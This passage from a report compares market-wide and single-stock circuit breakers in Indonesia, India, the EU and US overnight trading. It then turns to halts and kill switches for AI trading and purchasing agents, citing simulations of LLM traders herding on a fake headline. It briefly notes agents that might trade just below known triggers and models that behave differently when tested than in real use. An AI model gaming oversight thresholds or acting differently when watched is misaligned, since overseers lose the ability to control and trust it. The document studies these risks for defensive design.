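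The market would have halted on 8 April under either the old first trigger or the new one, since its 9.19% fall passed both thresholds. The change probably mattered more for what could follow, because under the old rules a further fall of less than one percentage point would have brought a second halt. The exchange removed any realistic chance of a second halt on any day. A crash can still continue from one day to the next, because both the stock limit and the index triggers start again from the new close. Two days with every stock at its limit would take the index down almost 28%, but only the first trigger could be reached on each day.

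Kontan's *Indonesia Stock Exchange Says 20% Fall Would See Trade Suspended for Day* (2025), a Reuters story, reported the 20% rule on the morning the market reopened but didn't mention that the stock limit prevents such a fall. The unreachable triggers do no direct harm and would become useful again if the exchange relaxed the stock limit. But investors who read the list of triggers will think they have three stages of protection when only one can take effect.

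Lowering the triggers would be an awkward fix. A second trigger must be well below 15% to be useful, but the closer it is to 8%, the more the arrangement resembles China's in 2016, when a 10% stock limit pushed the exchanges towards thresholds only two points apart. Korea avoids this problem because its stocks can fall 30%, so even its 20% trigger requires the average stock to fall only two-thirds of the way to its limit.

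### India exempts the stocks that matter most to its indexes

India's highest index trigger matches Indonesia's, but all of India's triggers can be reached. A 2001 circular from the securities regulator SEBI, *Index based market wide circuit breaker in compulsory rolling settlement*, set a 20% daily band for individual stocks but exempted those with derivatives, such as futures and options. The large companies that make up the main indexes, the Sensex and the Nifty, are exempt. If the band had covered them too, neither index could have fallen 20% unless every stock in it had fallen to its limit.

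In India, stocks with derivatives have a price band that starts at 10% either side of the previous close and widens if enough trading takes place near its edge. The broker Upstox says these stocks have no price bands, which is true only of fixed ones. Fyers, another broker, says the conditions for widening became stricter in June 2024 so that the band would move only in response to genuine trading. Under *Enhancement of Dynamic Price Bands for scrips in the Derivatives segment* (2024), a circular from NSE, the larger of India's two main stock exchanges, both edges of the band also move together. If a stock closed at 1,000 rupees, its band starts at 900 to 1,100. When the lower edge drops to 850, the upper edge drops to 1,050, and the exchange cancels any orders left outside the band.

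The starting width temporarily creates a problem like Indonesia's. While every stock has a 10% band, the index can fall 10% only if all its members fall to the bottom of their bands. If stocks with 60% of the weight are stuck at 10% down and the rest are down 7%, the index has fallen 8.8% and the market stays open. Some bands usually have to widen before the first market-wide halt can start. Stricter conditions for widening them protect better against a mistaken order, but could also delay the halt in a real crash.

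The market-wide rule also dates from 2001. SEBI's *Index based market-wide circuit breaker mechanism* (2015) describes coordinated nationwide halts in shares and share derivatives when either the Sensex or the Nifty moves by 10%, 15% or 20%. Using two indexes gives India a backup if one stops updating. The US lacked such a backup in May 2024, when live S&P 500 values stopped for an hour. Using two indexes also means that a bad price in either one could start a halt, though each averages enough large companies to make that unlikely.

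India originally converted its market-wide trigger percentages into index points once a quarter. If the index had risen 20% during a quarter, a 10% trigger would have fallen to about 8.3% of the index's new value. The US had a more severe version of this problem in 1997. According to The Hindu's *What are market wide circuit breakers?*, Indian exchanges have calculated the triggers from the previous day's close since 2013.

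The length of an Indian halt depends on the trigger and the time of day. A 10% move halts trading for 45 minutes before 1 p.m. and for 15 minutes between 1:00 and 2:30. A 15% move halts it for an hour and 45 minutes before 1 p.m. and for 45 minutes between 1:00 and 2:00. A 15% move after 2:00, or a 20% move at any time, closes the market for the day. The exchanges collect orders for 15 minutes before they reopen. The closure after 2:00 resembles one that CME and others proposed for the US without success.

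India's stock market halted twice in March 2020 and recovered after only one of the halts. On 13 March it fell 10% within minutes of opening, stopped for 45 minutes and finished the day about 4% up. On 23 March it halted after another 10% fall and finished about 13% down. Someone who judged the rule by only one of these days would reach opposite conclusions depending on which day they chose.

### Why the European Union has no common breaker

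European exchanges must be able to stop or restrict trading when prices move sharply, but EU law doesn't set the thresholds or require a market-wide halt. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, published the latest draft standards in its *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025). They let an exchange with an order book choose between a trading halt and a price collar, which rejects trades outside a range but lets trading continue inside it. Hong Kong uses a form of price collar, and Lee (2026) reports that after a sharp move, a major stock there trades within a band for five minutes.

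Each European exchange would normally have to use both a static reference price, such as the last auction price, and a dynamic one that follows recent trades. It must also review its thresholds at least once a year. Under the standards, exchanges must consider how easily each stock trades, how volatile it is, how often the safeguard has been triggered and what is happening in related markets. This last factor is the closest the standards come to a market-wide level, and each exchange applies it independently.

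The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025) reports that some of the firms ESMA consulted asked for exchanges to calibrate these safeguards by asset class. ESMA replied that exchanges may do so, but that they must still take account of a single stock or fund where its characteristics call for it.

The fall in European shares on 2 May 2022 is a good test of the European approach because it was caused by a mistake rather than bad news. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares and entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but an automated program sold about $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the rest. Sweden's main index fell about 8% within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. The STOXX Europe 600, a broad European index, fell about 3% at worst.

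A common breaker set at 7% on that broad index would not have triggered. A Swedish breaker might have, but so close to the bottom that it would mainly have interrupted the recovery. With Korea's one-minute condition, it might not have triggered at all. Tighter bands on each stock were better suited, since no company had become less valuable and trading needed to pause only briefly for buyers to arrive. On this evidence, the EU is right to focus on single stocks.

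The same episode also shows the weakness of leaving each exchange to act alone. One basket order reached several countries at once, through exchanges with different thresholds. The same share can also trade on several exchanges, and a halt on its main exchange doesn't automatically stop trading on the others. The New York Stock Exchange had this problem in May 2010. EU law requires an important exchange to tell its national regulator about a halt, so that regulators can decide whether to stop trading elsewhere. Regulators can do that by telephone in a long crisis, but not within five minutes. The EU could copy LULD's common bands and pauses without adopting an index circuit breaker.

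The case for a European market-wide halt is stronger when news causes a general fall. On 12 March 2020 the STOXX Europe 600 fell about 11%, past the 7% at which US trading stopped that day. European exchanges stayed open until their normal closing times, apart from interruptions in single stocks. This suggests that a large market can get through such a day without a general halt, though the comparison with the US is imperfect because the news, trading hours and mix of companies differed.

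A common breaker would also need one index that all the countries accepted, live prices from dozens of exchanges and a way to send one message to all of them. The US already had much of this infrastructure when it adopted LULD and the new market-wide triggers in 2012. In Europe, competing exchanges would have to pay to build it, and the US hasn't been able to measure the benefits of such a halt.

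Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the European safeguards work. ESMA had proposed that exchanges publish, at least once a year, when their halts and collars were triggered. Several firms objected that detailed figures could mislead investors or help manipulators, and ESMA dropped the requirement. Exchanges will instead describe to national regulators how often and why the safeguards were triggered. The public counts of US pauses and Korean interruptions have faults, but without them nobody outside the exchanges could have noticed that a threshold was too tight or that two rules were interfering with each other.

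## Which level protects overnight trading?

US exchanges now trade stocks for 23 hours a day, but both levels of protection operate together for only six and a half of those hours. From 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., only the single-stock level operates, with wide price bands that don't move and no automatic pauses. In the remaining nine and a half hours, before the opening and after the close, neither level operates.

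The night session began on Sunday 6 December 2026, mostly to serve overseas investors (Hürriyet Daily News, *US stock markets launch overnight trading*, 2026). Five exchanges planned to take part: Cboe's EDGX, 24X, Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and MEMX (Cboe, 2026). Private venues such as Blue Ocean already traded US stocks at night, but in small numbers. Overnight trading made up 0.8% of all US trading in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021, according to an estimate quoted in ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026).

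The single-stock hours in the table come from *SIP Extended Trading Hours Implementation* (2026), a guide from Nasdaq UTP SIP, the SIP for Nasdaq-listed stocks.

| Eastern Time | Single-stock level | Market-wide level |
|---|---|---|
| 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. | Fixed bands; halts only if the primary listing exchange chooses | None |
| 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. | No bands | None |
| 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Bands that follow the price; automatic pauses | Levels 1 and 2 until 3:25 p.m.; Level 3 until 4 p.m. |
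| 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. | No bands | None |
| 8 p.m. to 9 p.m. | Exchanges closed | Exchanges closed |

### Bands that stay put

The overnight bands come from Amendment 27 to the LULD plan, which the SEC approved on 5 August 2026 after receiving no public comments. Each evening the primary listing exchange takes two reference prices for a stock. One is the official closing price, and the other is the price of the last round-lot trade on any venue as of 7:45 p.m.

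lower band = lower reference price × 0.8

upper band = higher reference price × 1.2

Suppose a stock closes at $100 and its last trade by 7:45 p.m. is at $96. Its lower band is $76.80 and its upper band is $120, so from $96 it can fall 20% or rise 25% during the night. A large company's stock has a 5% band for most of the day, but that band moves with the price. The overnight band stays fixed, which makes it more like the daily limits in China and Indonesia.

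Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), a letter to the SEC on behalf of all the exchanges, explains that the second price accounts for news released after the close. Without it, a stock that had already dropped 25% by the evening would start the night outside its band. But big news makes the bands very wide. If a stock closes at $100 and drops to $60 on bad results, its bands are $48 and $120, so a mistaken order could trade at twice the latest price. Blue Ocean uses only the price of the last exchange trade as of 7:30 p.m., so its upper limit would be $72.

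The bands must also be at least $3 from the reference price if the stock closes at $1 or more, and at least $1 away if it closes below $1. For leveraged ETPs, the exchange multiplies both the 20% and the dollar minimum by the fund's leverage. The examples below assume that the two reference prices are the same.

| Security | Lower band | Upper band |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at $100 | $80 | $120 |
| Stock at $10 | $7 | $13 |
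| Stock at $2 | None in practice | $5 |
| Stock at 50 cents | None in practice | $1.50 |
| Triple-leveraged fund at $100 | $40 | $160 |

The exchanges wanted to avoid bands only a few cents wide. But $3 is more than 20% of any price below $15, and a stock priced at $3 or less has no real lower band because it can't fall by more than $3. The cheapest of these stocks also pause most often during the day, relative to their number.

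The exchanges' own rules provide some protection overnight. Nasdaq and EDGX don't accept market orders at night, so a repeat of May 2010, when such orders traded at one cent, is much less likely. Nasdaq also checks the price of each limit order, as the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) describes. It rejects a sell order priced more than 10% or 50 cents, whichever is greater, below the best bid. If the best bid is $1.95, it rejects any sell order below $1.45. But this threshold moves with the bid, so a series of orders could still push the price far down.

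A missing band could be a bigger problem. If the primary listing exchange sends no bands for a stock, the SIP publishes none and doesn't reuse the previous night's. During the day, an exchange may calculate a missing band itself from the reference price, but the overnight rules don't provide for this.

### Stuck until morning

A stock that gets stuck at its price band overnight can stay there until 4 a.m., whereas during the day a pause and an auction would release it.

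Suppose the stock that traded at $96 at 7:45 p.m. drops to $70 on bad news in the last ten minutes of the evening session. Its lower band is still $76.80. Holders can offer shares at that price all night, but nobody who has read the news will pay it. Traders may also not see that others would bid $70, because exchanges must block both the display of prices outside the bands and trades at those prices, according to the SEC's order. The overnight section of the plan, however, mentions only trades.

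The primary listing exchange may then declare a regulatory halt if it judges that a fair and orderly market requires one. Exchanges reject orders during the halt, which lasts for the rest of the night session. A halt that begins at 9:30 p.m. lasts six and a half hours, while a daytime Trading Pause can end after five minutes. For the stuck stock, the halt would mainly protect a careless buyer from paying $76.80.

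In the letter, the exchanges explain that they left out automatic pauses because they expect too few orders at night for an efficient reopening auction and had no other trusted way to restart trading. Their reasoning seems right, since an auction with a handful of orders could produce a worse price than the one that caused the halt.

The bands end at 4 a.m., again without an auction. Nasdaq cancels its overnight orders then, while EDGX carries eligible ones into the next session. A stock that has spent hours at its band can therefore move past it just as part of the order book disappears.

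Some overnight halts will have nothing to do with volatility. Cboe uses corporate action halts for events such as splits and mergers. According to the NYSE, stocks in these halts don't trade overnight, and many reopen by auction at 8 a.m. Anyone who counts overnight halts as a sign of market stress will need to exclude corporate action halts.

### No market-wide breaker at night

Only falls in the S&P 500 between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. can trigger the market-wide circuit breakers. Neither Amendment 27 nor the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's night session extends those hours. One public commenter suggested to the SEC that any longer trading day be more limited and include circuit breakers. Nasdaq replied that the safeguards from its existing early and late sessions would apply. The safeguards it listed included risk warnings, public price data and market surveillance, but not a market-wide halt.

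The breaker would also need a different measure of the market, because trades outside regular hours don't update a stock's official last price. An index based on those prices would stay the same all night, however far the stocks fell.

A Level 3 halt during the day could keep the night session closed. Nasdaq's *MWCB FAQ* and the CTA Plan overview both describe trading restarting in the 4 a.m. session after such a halt. These procedures are based on a schedule without a night session, and trades after 9 p.m. now carry the next day's date, so "the next trading day" could begin at 9 p.m. or 4 a.m. The SIP for Nasdaq-listed stocks carries a regulatory halt into the next session unless it has received a resume message. If the listing exchanges keep to their old timetable, those stocks will stay halted overnight.

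If a market-wide fall begins at night, each listing exchange can halt only its own stocks, with no assurance that the others will do the same. That would be closer to the improvised halts of October 1987 than to the coordinated system that replaced them.

The sessions from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. and from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. have even less protection. Exchanges can halt a stock for important news and cancel clearly erroneous trades, and Nasdaq's price check still applies. The exchanges ended the overnight bands at 4 a.m. so that prices could respond to company results, which often come out before the opening, without limits based on the previous day. This is reasonable for a company with news but less helpful for a stock with no news and few buyers, and early-morning trading is also thin.

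### Futures stop at 7%, stocks at 20%

Overnight, the E-mini can't trade more than 7% below its reference price, a limit CME chose in 2020 to match Level 1. Most stocks and unleveraged funds can fall 20%.

Suppose a fund that tracks the S&P 500 closes at $600 and is still at that price at 7:45 p.m. Its lower band is $480, while the E-mini's limit corresponds to a fund price of about $558. If bad news breaks at 1 a.m. and the E-mini drops to its limit, traders who still want to sell the whole market can sell the fund or individual stocks instead. The selling then moves from the most heavily traded S&P 500 future to a stock session with very few buyers.

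The fund's market makers would also have trouble. A firm that buys the fund at $550 can't hedge by selling E-minis, because nobody is buying them at the limit price. It will probably bid less for the fund or stop bidding, as ETF market makers did in August 2015. The fund could then fall well below the value of its holdings, with no pause to give other buyers time to arrive.

During the day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading in both stocks and futures. At night, a fall of that size can leave futures stuck at their price limit while stocks keep falling. If every stock in the index fell 20% overnight and opened at that price, Level 3 would close the market for the day soon after 9:30 a.m. People who traded overnight could have sold as prices fell, but those who waited for the opening would have almost no chance to sell.

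A tighter limit on stocks would also leave traders with less information. A 7% limit on funds, for example, would have removed much of what traders learned from SPY in March 2020 while the E-mini was stuck at its limit. MEMX's *Member Poll Results* recommends overnight bands of 10% for Tier 1 and 20% for Tier 2, which would narrow the gap between the limits on large stocks and futures but keep some of that information.

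### Why the exchanges started simply

The exchanges had practical reasons for a basic design. Private venues already used 20% limits, so overnight traders knew them, and one percentage for nearly every stock is easy to learn. The SIPs were already undergoing other large updates, so the listing exchanges calculate the bands. No national exchange had run overnight trading before, so the exchanges had little data for setting more precise limits.

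The exchanges admit in the letter that the bands may hold back price discovery "to some degree", but they expect the effect to be small. From trading on Blue Ocean, they estimated that the bands would affect no S&P 500 stocks and only about one other security on an average day, and less than 0.1% of volume. Blue Ocean already rejects orders beyond its own 20% limit, so the exchanges couldn't tell from its data how often prices would have gone further, and they counted securities that moved 18% instead.

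That is a sensible workaround, but an average is a poor guide to a night of general panic, when many stocks might reach their bands together. The estimate also shows that the bands will rarely take effect. A large stock could drop 15% on a mistaken order without reaching its band, and the exchanges would then have to decide whether to cancel the trades.

The exchanges plan to replace these rules in a second phase, which they hope will be ready by the fourth quarter of 2027. They expect the SIPs to take over the calculation, and the percentages may become lower and differ between the two tiers. The bands would also slide. If the best bid stayed at the upper band long enough, for example, the band would move up, so a stock could eventually reach any price. The stock stuck at $76.80 could then fall to $70 before morning.

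The exchanges' second-phase list doesn't include a market-wide breaker. The E-mini's 7% limit could trigger one, so that stocks and futures would stop together as they do during the day. But a burst of selling in futures at 3 a.m. could then close the whole stock market by mistake, and the exchanges don't yet trust an overnight auction to reopen even one stock.

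## What can designers of halts for automated agents take from this precedent?

Exchange halts already stop automated traders, because a price band or a market-wide halt applies to every order, whether it comes from a person, a simple program or an AI system. Some investors now trade through AI agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses and carries out actions without asking a person each time. By September 2026, Robinhood, a US broker, had reported more than 150,000 trading accounts that use such agents (Wang and Saxena, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 2026).

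Brokers and trading firms also have their own controls, below the two exchange levels. The SEC requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The EU requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can cancel all their unexecuted orders. Exchange halts respond to prices, so they do little to protect a firm from a fault in its own program. In 2012 a fault at the trading firm Knight Capital produced millions of mistaken orders and cost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes, according to a December 2025 technical note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

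### What regulators are considering

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2024) recommended that authorities and exchanges consider whether AI trading calls for new halts or different settings for existing ones. It proposed no figures, and warned that badly designed breakers can make volatility worse. It also noted that trading programs often sell or shut down when prices behave in unfamiliar ways. These limits protect each firm, but if many trigger together, the market loses its buyers. ETF market makers withdrew in much this way in August 2015.

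The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the UK financial system, asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests will focus on herding, in which many agents make the same trade. The BIS, a bank for central banks, is running one simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank that will compare LLM portfolio managers with rule-based ones (*Project Logos*, 2026).

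Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that this work could explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown (Breeden, 2026). She did not name a threshold, and said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

Existing market-wide breakers would stop AI agents along with everyone else. A breaker for AI agents alone would need a reliable label on every order they send. South Korea's sidecar is the nearest precedent because it suspends program orders while other trading continues, but its record in 2026 was mixed.

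Elsewhere, the discussion has been more general. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes non-binding guidance that covers AI agents, issued by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together national financial authorities, concentrated on cyber risk in its chair's August 2026 letter, according to ICMA's *Artificial intelligence regulatory developments tracker*. In the US, Democrats on a House committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions in June 2026 about herding and correlated trades by AI agents.

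Mondo Visione's *FIX Calls For Global Approach To AI* (2026) reports that the FIX Trading Community, which manages a standard language for trading messages, thinks established practices for algorithmic trading can be applied to many of the problems with AI. Those practices may help, but only if people who build agents adopt them. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic trading agents and found none that enforced a loss or position limit outside the LLM.

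### LLM traders meet a price band

Wang and Saxena also tested a version of LULD against a crowd of LLM traders. They first showed 108 market situations to three models (Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini), repeating each situation three times, and asked whether to buy, sell or hold. Half the situations included an unsourced headline that the SEC was investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their 300 shares.

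The researchers then simulated a market in one stock worth $100. Up to 800 agents traded it. Every four minutes, each agent made a decision the way one of the models had. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. With 400 agents, the fake headline pushed the price down by about 9.6% on average, and by at least 5% in every run. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%.

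Adding LULD's 5% band and five-minute pause changed little. Trading didn't pause in any of 300 headline runs, and with 400 DeepSeek agents the price still fell 8.2%. The agents' sales were spread over four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the band fell along with the price.

The real rule would probably do better than this. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $91 in four minutes. A band that continuously follows the average would stop the fall after about 3 minutes and 10 seconds, at $92.83. The US reference price moves only in steps of at least 1%, so it lags further behind, and the real band would stop the fall after 2 minutes and 40 seconds, at $94.05. More than a minute of selling would remain, and the SIP would hold the band still for up to 15 seconds. Buyers might clear the offers in time, but a pause looks more likely than zero in 300.

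In another test, a large sell program pushed the price down 9.2% without agents and 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. LULD paused trading about twice per run and limited the fall to 12.9%. The simulated pause held the agents' orders in sequence, but a real pause would collect orders for an auction, which might attract more buyers.

Two controls inside the trading system worked much better. One froze an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall in the price. The other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. Together they limited the headline's effect to 1.1% and kept the agents from deepening the larger crash. The freeze applies to each agent separately, but all the agents watch the same price, so they stop at the same time. In practice it is a market-wide halt that applies only to agents. Its drawback is that even in hours with no shock, it froze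 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times on average.

What an agent does when it reaches its limit matters as much as where the limit is set. When the researchers replaced the 3% trading stop with an order to sell at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. A safeguard on an individual agent should therefore stop it from trading rather than force it to sell.

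The simulation is biased towards halts because its other traders know what the stock is worth and keep buying. It also has only one stock and no index, so it can't show how single-stock and market-wide halts interact. It does suggest a milder remedy than a halt, which is to have agents make decisions at different intervals. When those intervals ranged from one to ten minutes across the population, the headline crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents, rather than in every run. With 600 agents, it still crashed the market in 97% of runs.

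### Who proposes halts for AI agents in general?

Several researchers want similar safeguards for agents that shop, negotiate or share computing resources. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could require a pause when the behaviour of interacting AI systems passes set thresholds, and cites the 2010 flash crash as a precedent. It also suggests returning the systems to their earlier strategies. An operator can do this by reloading an earlier version of a program, which an exchange can't do with human traders.

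*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) compares future markets of AI agents with high-frequency trading, where programs act faster than people can respond. A halt would have to be automatic for this reason, but the comparison doesn't show how one should work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tiered design. The mildest measures raise costs or limit requests for particular agents or parts of a market, and the strongest pauses all non-essential activity. Possible triggers include a jump in transactions between agents, one group taking over a resource, and agents creating new tools unusually fast.

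*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a market for insurance or energy in which a small price cut sends many shopping agents to one seller. The seller raises its price, the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. The report recommends delays between an agent's decision and its purchase, and tiered circuit breakers that respond when many agents switch together.

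Other designs stop one agent at a time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a pause before a risky action. *AESP* (2026), a payment system for agents, lets the person responsible for an agent freeze it.

| Proposal | Levels | Trigger | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | One | Thresholds of behaviour, without numbers | Not specified |
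| Tomašev and colleagues | Several, up to a full pause | Named measures, without numbers | After the problem has been classified and, if necessary, contained |
| Reid and colleagues | Several, up to a full pause | Agents switching together, or total use of a shared resource, without numbers | Not specified |
| *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* | One agent | A check before a risky action | When a set condition is met, or after an optional time limit |
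| *AESP* | One agent | A person's command | Restarting the software doesn't lift the freeze |

The tiered proposals most resemble the US arrangement, but they don't specify how a limit at the lower level would affect the measure that triggers the higher level. The SEC asked the same question about LULD in 2011.

### A marketplace that can't see its own panic

Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents buy electronic parts for different companies in one marketplace. The marketplace suspends an agent for an hour when its spending within ten minutes reaches $5,000. It stops all trading when 200 active agents have each spent at least $4,000 within ten minutes.

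A false report of a shortage then reaches 100 agents a minute, and each starts to spend $1,000 a minute. An agent begins to count towards the market-wide stop after four minutes, and the marketplace suspends it after five. It therefore counts for only one minute. The number of agents in the count at any time is

agents counted = *r* × (*L* − *W*) / *s*

where *r* is the number of agents that start panic-buying each minute, *L* is the spending at which the marketplace suspends an agent, *W* is the spending at which the agent begins to count, and *s* is what it spends per minute. Here the result is 100 × ($5,000 − $4,000) / $1,000, or 100 agents, only half the number needed. After 15 minutes the marketplace has suspended every agent, and together they have spent $5 million. The market-wide stop has never triggered.

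The outcome depends on what the market-wide stop measures.

| Trigger for the market-wide stop | Time until it triggers | Total spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| 200 active agents at $4,000 or more | Never | $5 million |
| 20% of active agents at $4,000 or more | 10 minutes | $3.75 million |
| 200 agents at $4,000 or more, including suspended ones | 6 minutes | $1.75 million |
| Total spending of $1.5 million within ten minutes | 5.5 minutes | $1.5 million |

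The fault is worse than the one paused stocks cause in the S&P 500, because a suspended agent disappears from the count altogether. It is more like the fault that unopened stocks caused in August 2015.

Using a percentage of active agents helps, but the stop comes late and could trigger by mistake. If maintenance took 950 agents offline, ten busy ones among the remaining 50 would stop the marketplace. Including suspended agents fixes the delay, but then a bad software update in one company's 200 agents could stop everyone. Software faults have paused dozens of stocks in the same way without a general sell-off.

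Total spending is the best of the four measures, because purchases stay in the total after the marketplace suspends the buyer. But it leaves out attempted purchases that the per-agent limit blocks. The marketplace should record these attempts separately, so it can tell whether the panic has ended or the limit is hiding it.

A wider gap between the two per-agent thresholds would also help. If each agent entered the count at $3,000, it would stay there for two minutes, and the count would just reach 200. But if the false report spread to only 50 agents a minute, the count would again stop at 100. Like LULD's moving average, such a count can miss trouble that spreads slowly.

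### Should agents know where the thresholds are?

Reid and colleagues want to keep the triggers for breakers on shared resources secret so that agents can't exploit them. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) warns that trading agents that learn from experience might trade just below a trigger or profit from predictable behaviour after a halt. It suggests supplementing the usual price triggers with order flow, the supply of buyers and sellers, and signs of coordination.

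Stock exchanges publish their thresholds, and traders in March 2020 valued a rule they already knew. Keeping thresholds secret would also do little to reduce the magnet effect, because an agent that expects to be shut out has a reason to buy early even if it doesn't know exactly when the stop will come. After several stops, it could estimate the threshold anyway. China's experience suggests that the gap between a short first halt and a long closure matters more than secrecy does. A marketplace could keep its exact figures secret but announce how long each stop lasts and how trading resumes.

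### Stopping everywhere, then starting again

An agent suspended on one marketplace may move to another, as stock orders did when the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in May 2010. Linked marketplaces and payment services therefore need a single stop message that their software acts on automatically. A manual stop like CME's in March 2020 would leave agents time to place many orders.

The agent may also have passed work to others. If it has asked a second agent to negotiate with a supplier, suspending the first won't stop the negotiation. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want any system that interrupts agents to keep track of the tasks those agents have delegated. Stopping every dependent agent is safer but interrupts more work. *Recursive Governance* (2026) simulates a system of 17 agents in which one agent's failure blocks six others that depend on it directly or indirectly. The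 simulation labels direct dependents differently from indirect ones so that people know which to check first.

Designers also need to plan the restart. If 1,000 agents resume at once with orders they prepared before the halt, the panic may continue. The marketplace could first publish current prices and stock levels, then have each agent decide again, and then match the new orders together as a reopening auction does. The spending limits must be working before the first purchase, unlike the price bands that arrived late after some pauses in August 2015.

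One restart rule in the proposals keeps a marketplace closed until someone has classified the problem, which could take days. Another reopens it after a fixed time, which could be before anyone has found the fault. A Trading Pause combines the two approaches, with a minimum length that the exchange can extend.

Drills could be more informative for agents than for stock markets, because the operators of a marketplace can copy its agents into a simulation and run the same panic many times with different limits. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests of this kind for agents from different organisations. However, Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so a successful drill doesn't guarantee that a real restart will be orderly. Operators also need the equipment in place before they can test it, and Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information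 company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks had no kill switches for AI models or no procedures for reporting their failures.

### What a stock market has and agents may lack

A 7% fall in the S&P 500 means much the same thing to everyone who trades US shares. Agents that book travel, write software and buy parts share no such measure. Their operators can count messages or add up spending, but either might double because of a panic or just a busy day. A market-wide stop is easier to design for agents that buy similar things in one place.

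US exchanges also share central feeds, the SIPs, whereas records of what agents do are usually divided among the organisations that run them. Reid and colleagues propose shared logs and a common way to identify each agent's owner. Identifying owners also matters for limits on individual agents, because a company could avoid a $5,000 limit by running ten agents unless the marketplace can add up their spending. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent to have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner before it could take part.

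A market-wide stop needs an authority that everyone must obey. A company that runs all the agents in a system can stop them itself. Organisations that share a marketplace can agree on common rules, as US exchanges did under the SEC's supervision. Reid and colleagues point out that no central authority governs agents on the open internet.

The nearest substitute for a main switch there would be a service that many agents depend on, such as a payment network or the company that runs their model. Cutting off that service would also stop agents that were working properly, some of them on essential tasks. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar concern that kill switches could disrupt critical functions. Designers would have to rely mainly on limits on individual agents in such a setting. European exchanges got through 12 March 2020 with only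 their single-stock safeguards, but each could at least stop trading on its own market.
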